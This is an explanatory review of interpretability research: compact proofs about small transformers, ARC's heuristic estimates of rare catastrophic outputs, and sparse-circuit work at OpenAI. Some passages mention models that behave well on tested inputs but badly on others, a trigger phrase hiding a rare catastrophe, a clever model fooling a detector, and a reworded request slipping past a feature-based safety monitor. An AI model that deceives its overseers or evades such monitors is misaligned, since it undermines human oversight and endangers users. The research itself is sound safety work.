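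The model's output is a sum of contributions from three paths. One path determines how much attention each number gets, another determines what the head passes on from it, and a third runs from the last number to the output without going through the head. Gross and colleagues studied each path separately and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 40, 7, 39, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 40, about 23% to 39 and almost none to the others. If we replace 39 with 36, the share that goes to 40 rises above 99%.

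Copying means that attending to 40 raises 40's output score more than any other number's. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences. The order of the numbers and the direct path matter very little. When Gross and colleagues ablated the effect of position on attention, accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points.

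### The theorem and its two parts

The explanation shows why the model usually answers correctly, but not how often. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove theorems of the form "the model's average score over all inputs is at least b". The score can be anything we can define exactly. They scored a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and weighted all inputs equally, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

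Each proof has two parts:

- a general argument that a certain computation on the weights never gives a result above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are;
- a record of running that computation on the weights of one trained model, which gives b.

A person writes the general argument once, and it is short. Almost all of the proof's length is in the computation, so Gross and colleagues measured length by counting arithmetic operations. Because the general argument holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation can lead to a low b but not to a false theorem.

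A computation that always returns 0 satisfies the general argument, but its bound is uninformative because accuracy can't be lower than 0. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof as long as possible. Useful proofs lie between these extremes. All of these proofs treat the weights as exact numbers, and Gross and colleagues left the effects of computer rounding for later work.

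### Assuming the worst

An ordinary ablation tests what happens when the unexplained part of a network is replaced with a single value, such as its average. A proof has to cover all the values that actually occur, but checking each of them would make the proof as long as a brute-force one. A shorter proof therefore has to assume that the unexplained part takes whichever possible value does the most harm, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation.

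In one closely studied model, if the head attended only to the largest number, the right answer would typically lead every other answer by at least 7 points. A smaller number in the input can favour some wrong answer by about 43 points. To save work, we assume the full 43 points every time instead of looking up which answer each smaller number favours and by how much.

Suppose the second-largest number is 1 below the largest. It gets 1/3.4 as much attention as the largest, so it could add about 13 points to a wrong answer, which is more than the right answer's lead of 7. We therefore can't prove that the model is right, although it almost always is. If the second-largest number is 3 below the largest, it could add only about 1 point, so we can prove that the model is right.

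### What each shortcut saves and loses

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 models. The table shows some of the averages. Unexplained dimensions are roughly the numbers a proof still has to look up because the explanation does not supply them.

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
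| Brute force | Nothing | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | The three paths, and the unimportance of order | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | Also, that larger numbers get more attention | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | Also, that attention depends almost only on size | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cheaper bound on the errors | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

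The brute-force proof takes about 140 trillion operations, and the cubic proof takes about 34 million. The second is called cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here.

The cubic proof saves work because the head only takes a weighted average. Take the input 40, 10, 25, 3. For any wrong answer, either 10 or 25 helps it more. Replacing both with whichever helps more leaves the wrong answer at least as strong. So if the model gets 40, 10, 10, 3 and 40, 25, 25, 3 right, along with a few similar sequences, it also gets 40, 10, 25, 3 right. We therefore only need to check sequences made from a largest number, a last number and one other. There are 87,360 such triples, and for each we assume the least favourable order. This loses less than 5 percentage points.

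The sub-cubic proof can't go through all the triples, so it groups together the numbers that are far enough below the largest and assumes the worst case for the whole group. If another number is too close to the largest, the sequence is counted as wrong. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied closely, this rule alone counts about 6.9% of the sequences as wrong.

Taking worst cases separately also loses accuracy. Suppose two contributions to the right answer depend on the same number. When that number is small they are 0 and 10, and when it is large they are 10 and 0, so they always add up to 10. Adding the lowest value of each gives 0, a total that never occurs. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of the shared number from one contribution to the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

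The low-rank proof replaces the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which a number's score rises with its size and does not depend on the last number in the input. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one in the table, so the replacement loses little. Simplifying the direct path as well lowers the bound to 61.0%.

These last shortcuts hardly change the total number of operations, because every proof still has to compute the full copying table. Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid this. They think this is because they don't fully understand how the model's weights produce the copying.

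### Measuring what is left unexplained

Unexplained dimensionality is one way to measure how much of a model's behaviour a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free parameters needed to describe that behaviour completely, if the structure the proof assumes is correct.

Brute force assumes no structure, so we have to record 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only three tables of 64 × 64 numbers and a few small ones, about 2¹⁴ numbers in total. The low-rank attention proof needs about 2¹², the size of one 64 × 64 table.

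Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions, which supports the idea that understanding makes proofs shorter. But 100 of the 102 strategies combine the same few tricks, so they are not independent tests. The shorter proofs also generally proved weaker bounds, because every simplification departs a little from what the model computes. Within one type of proof, the bounds were tighter for models that fit the explanation better. This relationship was clear, but the fit explained at most 41% of the variation in the bounds.

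The clearest success was with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, some of them to find the largest of 20 numbers. A brute-force proof for 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. The actual accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

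We also learn more from a bound on accuracy than from an average measured on a sample of inputs. The proof divides the inputs into groups and establishes that the model is right on every input in some of them, so nobody can make the model fail by choosing unusual inputs from those groups. The cubic proof for four numbers gives no such guarantee for nearly 790,000 sequences, although the model gets most of them right.

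### How small errors compound

Gross and colleagues identified one main obstacle to better proofs. Parts of a trained network look like noise. When we don't know how the noise in one part combines with the noise in the next, we have to assume the worst case.

Suppose each unit in a network multiplies 100 numbers from the layer below by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. Each incoming number is off by 0.01, too high or too low at random. Most of the errors cancel, so the sum is typically off by about 0.01. If all the errors pushed the sum the same way, it would be off by 0.1. After four such layers, the typical error is still about 0.01, but if we assume the worst at each layer, the bound on the error grows tenfold per layer and reaches 100.

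The same thing happens in the real model, whose table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, then needed to know how much the leftover noise could change the difference between two numbers' scores. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on this scale.

| How to bound the effect of the noise | Result |
|---|---|
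| Multiply the four leftover matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Bound how much each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply the bounds | 43 |
| Do the same with a cruder measure of size that is quicker to compute | 2,732 |

The true effect is about a quarter of one step between neighbouring numbers. The crudest bound allows an effect of about 390 steps, although the numbers only run from 0 to 63, so we couldn't use it to rule out that the head attends more to 0 than to 63.

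The low-rank proof relies on a better method, which brought the bound down to 5.67, still less than one step. But the method requires multiplying some of the matrices. Without any multiplication, it gives 97, or about 14 steps. We can then be sure of the answer only when the largest number is much larger than the rest, which is why the quadratic proof guarantees so little.

These bounds are all correct. But random errors nearly always cancel, and there may be no short proof that they do in a particular network. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across layers. They suggested settling for estimates of the typical case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has pursued this idea.

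### Networks that learned arithmetic

The first model had no neurons, and neurons make proofs much harder. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer with 512 neurons that had learned to add on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described what goes into these neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons compute the output from the input.

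Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up the areas of narrow rectangles, one per neuron. The total area gives the scores for the possible answers. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so at any point the top of a rectangle is off by at most twice the distance to where the rectangle meets the curve. Adding up these limits bounds the total error for every input without running the neurons on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

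The proved bounds on the error were between 48% and 70% of the correct value, while the actual error was 3–5%. A bound of 100% would be empty, so the proof does establish something, but its bounds are more than ten times the actual error. Some rectangles are too tall and others too short, and Yip and colleagues could not show with a short proof how much these errors cancel. Their result also covers only the approximation inside the neurons, so it doesn't bound how often the model answers correctly.

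*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to choose between competing explanations of how a network combines reorderings. Each network had learned to take any two of the 120 reorderings of five objects and output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying them in succession. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had concluded that such networks turn reorderings into matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the networks instead track families of reorderings, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place.

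Wu and colleagues found that the networks store a small set of evenly spaced vectors, which the matrices only permute. In a network for four objects, these vectors form the corners of a tetrahedron. Both accounts had missed this structure.

To turn this explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues built an idealized network that follows it exactly. Because of the symmetry, running the idealized network once checks it for all 14,400 pairs of reorderings. They then bounded how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealized network, and the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network also gives the right answer.

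Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time brute force took. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. When they examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked the neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks that did fit, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

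The account based on families of reorderings gave a bound of 0% for every network. Ordinary experiments had not exposed its gaps. Stander and colleagues had supported it by altering parts of the network and watching the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network where the account could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. But a bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the proof may have been too loose. Wu and colleagues say this may have happened here, since the account describes real features of the networks.

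### Attempts on larger models

The proofs have not scaled up since then. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) used standards from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with sparse autoencoders, circuits and other methods. They found compact proofs promising, partly because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi was not a neutral judge, having worked on the proofs about reorderings, but the paper acknowledges the method's main weakness. Nobody knew how to apply it to much larger models, with more noise from superposition, and still get a non-vacuous bound. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reported that work of this kind was still limited to small models.

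Other researchers have tried to prove narrower claims. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched image-processing networks for circuits that provably agree with the whole network on a continuous range of inputs. They used neural network verifiers, programs that prove limits on a network's output for every input in a region.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automatic solver to check small circuits in transformers. The solver either confirms that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program on a stated set of inputs or finds a counterexample. The paper rules out verifying whole language models as a goal. Attempts to find suitable circuits in trained models had failed, so the researchers built models that they could verify. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with an observation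 about attention on one input, such as which positions get the most attention. They then prove that the observation still holds when the input changes by a limited amount.

The work closest to real language models is about tools for interpreting them. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar but imitate what a layer of neurons computes. They first showed that the readings from these tools are fragile. In one example, the strongest features for a request were about culturing a pathogen. After a slight rewording that kept the meaning, the strongest features were about workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on these features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

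Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove bounds on how far such a stand-in can depart from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. The bounds were substantial at every layer and grew in the later ones. Attacks also found large errors in the later layers, so the growth was not only due to loose bounds. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind cut its bound by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three were certain to stay among the strongest when the wording changed. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings.

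Each of these guarantees applies to only one layer. A proof about the whole model would have to follow every possible rewording through all the layers, and the worst-case bounds quickly become too loose to be useful, much as they did for Gross and colleagues. Ladner and Althoff instead ran a sample of rewordings and covered the region between the results at each layer, but other rewordings may fall outside that region. They estimate that the region they could handle at GPT-2's sixth layer was about five times too small to link the layers into a single proof.

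All of this is very far from a proof about how a modern language model behaves. The largest Gemma 3 model has more than three million times as many parameters as the model that finds the largest of four numbers. Ladner and Althoff worked with a real language model, but they proved only that one layer and its stand-in stay within a certain distance of each other near particular sentences, not how often the model is right.

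Besides the difficulty of size, a proof needs an exact definition of success. This is easy to give for "output the largest number", but nobody has given one for Olah's example, that a model will never lie.

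## Estimates in place of proofs: the Alignment Research Center

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves unexplained, which is why even the bounds on tiny transformers were loose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that funded the first compact proofs, once described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but it now looks for estimates. An estimate can be wrong, but ARC still holds its methods to a mathematical standard. For the same amount of computing, the methods should be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs.

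### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often estimate what they cannot prove. In one example, each whole number up to 2^30 (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer, speaking only for himself, compares two ways of estimating the average score.

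One way is to sample. Suppose we score 1,000 numbers chosen at random and find 480 with +1 and 520 with −1. Their average is −0.04, and we assume that the other billion numbers average about the same.

The other way is to treat the scores as independent coin flips, because we know of no reason for them to favour either sign or for one number's score to help predict another's. We start with an estimate of 0, and each number we check changes only its own share of the total. After the same 1,000 numbers, the estimate is −40 divided by 2^30, or about −0.00000004. If the scores do behave like coin flips, the typical error is about 0.00003 for this estimate and about 0.03 for the sample average.

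Mathematicians can prove that the two signs are equally common in the long run. When Winer wrote, nobody had proved that the scores of different numbers are unrelated, though he noted that the Riemann hypothesis would imply it. But one can make the estimate without either proof.

This kind of reasoning is called a heuristic argument. It chains together numerical approximations that nobody has rigorously justified. The most important is the presumption of independence, under which we treat two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related, and then revise the estimate. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to formalize this presumption in 2022.

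The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) gives a small example. A circuit has three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One check passes if inputs 1 and 2 are both 1, another passes if inputs 2 and 3 are both 1, and the circuit outputs 1 if both checks pass. Each check passes a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But both checks use input 2, so the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. Anyone who notices the shared input can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

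ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if you deduce it from the structure of the computation, but it has no formal definition of the word. Winer's working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. The rule covers a network's parts as well as its outputs, so you can't conclude that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated on 100 inputs. The rule still allows you to choose at random which parts to examine closely.

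The rule can give strange answers. Suppose we estimate from a crude argument that a network's average output is 0, then run it on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's estimator should give 100/2^n, which is almost 0, until someone gives it an explanation of why the output is always 1. ARC accepts this because it worries about networks that behave well on every input anyone tries but badly on others, and sampling can't detect the bad behaviour.

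### A catastrophe with three conditions

Suppose developers have a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and they want to know how often it will label one catastrophic. They study the detector and find that it does this only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million.

If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18, so the developers would need about 10^18 runs to estimate it by direct sampling. ARC calculates that they need about 3 million if they estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results. That is the bare minimum, since a one-in-a-million condition occurs only once on average in a million runs, and often not at all. With 100 million runs for each condition, the developers would see it about 100 times, give or take 10. That makes 300 million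 runs in total, still less than a billionth of what direct sampling requires.

Now suppose the conditions are not independent. A certain phrase appears in one input in 10 million, and whenever it does, all three conditions hold. Each condition can still hold on one input in a million overall, so measuring them separately reveals nothing unusual. But the probability of a catastrophe is now at least 10^−7, 100 billion times the estimate.

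A proof could not go wrong like this. If we know only how often each condition holds, we can prove only that they all hold together at most one time in a million, which is the actual rate if they always coincide. This bound is correct with or without the phrase, but it is a trillion times too high if the conditions are independent.

Once someone discovers the phrase, they can easily repair the estimate by adding the phrase's probability, 10^−7, to the negligible chance that the three conditions coincide without it. But an estimate that still needs repair looks exactly like a correct one. Gentzen went beyond finitistic reasoning by adding one assumption that he could state in advance, whereas ARC adds a presumption that it expects to be false in some cases and relies on someone to find them.

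### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that if a network's behaviour differs from a good heuristic estimate by more than chance would explain, some structure accounts for the difference, and someone could always find it. ARC turned this belief into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, by comparing estimates with random sampling.

The goal is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. If we run the network on N random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. For an output that is 0 or 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, so 10,000 runs typically give an error of 0.005.

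ARC first tried to state the principle in terms of the network's weights, an estimator, and a piece of advice that describes the network's structure. But then the advice could state the average output, and the estimator could copy it. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts. The estimator is given one part, called the context, and has to find the average output over the other. For example, the context might be the topic of a request and the other part its wording. The advice has to be written before anyone knows the context, and it is too short to list an answer for every possible context.

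The main version of the principle states that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that meets the following standard. For every setting of the weights, there is some advice, at most about as long as the weights themselves, such that for every N:

- the estimator takes at most about as much time as N runs of the network;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no greater than the average error from N random samples.

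"About" means up to a constant factor. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because a context might encode a complicated program, and whoever writes the advice cannot explain a program they have not seen.

The main version states that good advice exists but gives no way to find it. ARC also works with an easier version for random weights and a more practical one for trained networks.

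| Version | Weights it covers | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | Random | None needed |
| Main | Every possible setting | Has to exist |
| "Train and explain" | Whatever a training process produces, on average over its random choices | A second process has to find it in about the time that training takes |

To see why ARC asks only that the estimator match random sampling, suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends on only 10 of them, with no further pattern. Those 10 bits have 1,024 possible settings, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of them. The advice can tell the estimator which bits matter, but the estimator must then check the settings one by one. With enough time for 512 runs, it checks half of them and assumes the rest are split evenly between 0 and 1. Its typical error is about 0.011, a modest improvement on the 0.022 or so for random sampling with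 512 runs. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks because they have much more structure.

The conjecture is bold. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it would let us estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategies.

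ARC does not expect people to understand the advice. Only the estimator has to use it, so it might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, can therefore pursue this plan even though he believes people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work.

The estimator doesn't have to check the advice either. False advice can therefore produce a false estimate, whereas a mistaken explanation in a compact proof can only weaken the bound. ARC thinks this is acceptable in the "train and explain" version, which already requires the estimates to be accurate on average. Requiring checkable advice would also make the estimator much slower, by a factor as large as the number of weights. Without that check, an estimate for a particular network comes with no proof that it is right, and any confidence in it has to come from a theorem about the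 method or from tests on similar networks.

### From rare outputs to wide random networks

ARC first worked on small language models. Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating how often such a model produces an output too rare to show up in a sample. Searching for inputs that produced the output worked best, but white-box methods, which use the model's internals, also beat naive sampling (Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*). ARC then moved to simpler networks, where it could hope to prove how accurate its methods were.

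The clearest result so far is for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Suppose two inputs independently follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times the other, then replaces any negative result with 0. The sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A standard formula gives the neuron's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. We calculated this from the weights, without running the neuron on any inputs.

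Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow bell curves. But in a wide network each neuron adds up many numbers, and such sums are usually close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues track the means, the variances and correlations, and a series of smaller corrections that measure how far the numbers depart from bell curves. Their method, cumulant propagation, approximates these quantities, called cumulants, for each layer from those of the layer before. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but usually gives a better estimate if the network is wide enough.

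Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of any fixed depth, their best method reaches a given error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The theorem applies when the required error is small enough compared with the width and the neurons apply a polynomial to their input. Practical networks mostly use other functions, so the researchers tested those by experiment. At a width of 256, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version began to do worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations; in running time, the method was often slower than sampling because ARC had not optimized the code.

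It did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it tested whether a number exceeded 3, and estimated how often this happened. With a computing budget equal to about 5,695 runs of the network, the estimates had a relative error of less than 30% for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000. Sampling the network 5,695 times would have only about a 1% chance of producing such an event even once.

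According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026), the decision to compete with sampling also led ARC to two adjustments to cumulant propagation, a method it had introduced in 2022. Without them, the method's error does not shrink as the network gets wider. One adjustment is to treat separately the cases where the same neuron appears more than once in a correlation, since those terms stay large in wide networks. Before ARC decided to compete with sampling, it had no way to tell whether an estimate was good enough.

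### Multiplying conditions that are not quite independent

ARC has also studied problems that resemble the three-condition catastrophe, such as estimating the probability that a random direction in space lies on a given side of each of several planes through the origin. Each condition holds half the time. If two planes are at right angles, both conditions hold 1/4 of the time, as independence predicts. But if the arrows perpendicular to the planes, pointing toward the chosen sides, are 60 degrees apart, both hold 1/3 of the time. With many planes in many dimensions, these small dependencies add up, and there is no simple formula for the probability that all the conditions hold.

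ARC's method adds one condition at a time. After each step, it replaces the increasingly complicated result with a simpler approximation that keeps the information most likely to matter for the remaining conditions. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (May 2026), this roughly matches or beats sampling for random planes and for counting the solutions of random logical formulas in which every clause has three parts. ARC is further behind on the permanent, a sum over all the ways to pick one entry from each row and column of a table. All of these problems are random, so they require no advice.

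### The white-box estimation challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on ARC's methods for random networks. Contestants could use any technique, including sampling, within a fixed budget of operations. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that its own methods broke down as networks got deeper, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

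The results of the first phase went against that expectation. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant surveyed the published entries with the help of a language model. In that survey, tracking cumulants up to the third order was 46 times as good as sampling at a depth of 4, but only 1.3 times as good, and unstable, at a depth of 32.

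Some successful entries used the structure of the problem to choose better inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread directions and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Another entry combined sampling with calculation from the weights. It calculated the average activity in the sixth layer, measured how far the sample was from that average, and used the difference to correct the final estimate, which cut the error by a factor of 2.4. The leaders' errors were about a hundred times smaller than those of the best published entries, but the leaders had not explained their methods when the survey appeared.

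The result is consistent with ARC's theorem, which is about networks that get wider while their depth stays fixed. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to a power equal to the order of the cumulants. That ratio is 1/64 for the four-layer networks on which ARC did well and 1/8, eight times as large, for those in the contest's first phase. At third order, the squared error could therefore be 8³, or 512, times as large.

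For the second phase, the organizers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which returned the ratio of depth to width to 1/64. They did this to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Submissions closed on October 17. A win for ARC's approach in this phase would support the theory for wide networks, but it would not change the result for narrow, deep ones. ARC does not yet know how to match sampling as depth grows without limit, even when the weights are random.

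### Training against an estimate

ARC wants these estimates so that developers can train safer models. Winer describes the plan as follows:

1. Watch a model's training and record new structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, along with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe.
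4. Adjust the model's weights to lower the estimate.

In ordinary training, developers can correct only the failures that occur. If a dangerous event is rare enough, it may never occur in training, and the finished model may be unprepared for it. An estimator might reveal how the event could happen, and training could then make it less likely even if no one has seen it. ARC has tried training against an estimate only on a very small scale. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

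The plan needs several things that don't exist yet, including a definition of catastrophe exact enough to estimate its probability. A clever model might also learn to fool whatever detector the developers build. ARC hopes to notice when an output looks safe for an unusual reason, but Winer writes that he cannot even begin to explain how this would work. No one can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework, but Winer thinks it is safe to learn such facts by sampling because the outside world, unlike the model, hasn't been through training that may have optimized it to deceive us.

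### The missing step to trained networks

The most obvious objection is that nobody needs to know what a random network does. Cumulant propagation can safely drop the high-order cumulants in a random network because the low-order ones matter most, but training creates the kinds of dependence that this method ignores. A few particular high-order cumulants may then matter a great deal, as the trigger phrase did in the three-condition example.

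ARC replies that every network starts out random. It compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, and still has to work out the step from one stage of training to the next. At each stage, the advice would be updated to specify which additional dependencies to track. ARC has made only partial progress even on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final set of weights. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding structure and using it, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

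Another objection is that good advice may exist but be too hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, we couldn't find the advice by studying the finished network.

ARC proposes watching the training instead, when the structure first appears. One idea is to look for short descriptions of how the weights came about. AlphaZero, for instance, learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules, the training program and the random numbers it used are in principle a complete description of the network. But recovering the network from that description means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. If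 finding the advice took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

This answers the objection only if explaining a network takes roughly as much computing as training it, and nobody has shown that it does. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned as executive director in 2026 to work on the problem. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Christiano thinks everything a network does very likely has a good explanation, but he puts the chance below 50% that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour.

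Christiano estimates an overall chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems become capable enough to make its work obsolete. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the approach is now specific enough to test.

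## Complete explanations of small parts: circuits in sparse models

ARC is willing to use explanations that no person can follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI wanted people to understand every detail, so they made the network simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models with most weights set to zero, then explained a few simple behaviours down to individual connections.

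### Training a network with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which in effect removes those connections. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. So few connections make it hard for a neuron to take part in many unrelated computations, and for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

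The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node in the model an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, or a single number that a layer or attention head reads, computes or writes. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data. An algorithm then adjusted the switches, but not the weights, to leave as few nodes on as possible while the model still gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, so the algorithm only approximates it, and the researchers removed some leftover nodes by hand.

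These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because today's chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues argue that even specialized hardware could not eliminate the difference.

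For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The team could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

### How one model closes a quotation

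A quoted string in Python can start with a single or a double quotation mark but must end with the same kind. After `print('hello`, for instance, the model should predict `')` and not `")`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two stages.

First, an early layer computes two numbers for each token. One neuron, the quote detector, is active on an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes.

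A later attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type. An attention head compares a number from the current token, called the query, with a number from each token so far, called the key. The larger their product, the more attention that token gets. Here the key comes from the quote detector and the query is always positive, so the head attends mostly to the opening mark. It passes on an average of the quote types, weighted by attention. With made-up numbers and a query of 1, the calculation looks like this:

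| Token | Quote detector (key) | Quote type | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| `('` | 4 | −1 | 96% |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 2% |

The weighted average is −0.96, so the model predicts a single quotation mark. If the text had opened with a double quotation mark, the average would be +0.96.

The explanation treats the query as a constant, which is only approximately true. Fixing the query at one value over all the training data raised the model's loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. The simplification therefore loses about 18% of what the query contributes.

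Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full model and found that it does. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. This is better evidence for the explanation than a good fit to the original examples, because the researchers used it to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

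The team interpreted three circuits by hand, spending roughly a day on each. The third circuit looks up whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text.

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Connections between these parts and the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close a quotation | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Close a list | 6 channels | 283 |
| Recall a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

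The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit just by reading the weights, without choosing a task first. They think this would be difficult for the list circuit. The simple description of that circuit also leaves out 59 channels and neurons, with another 1,217 connections.

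### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

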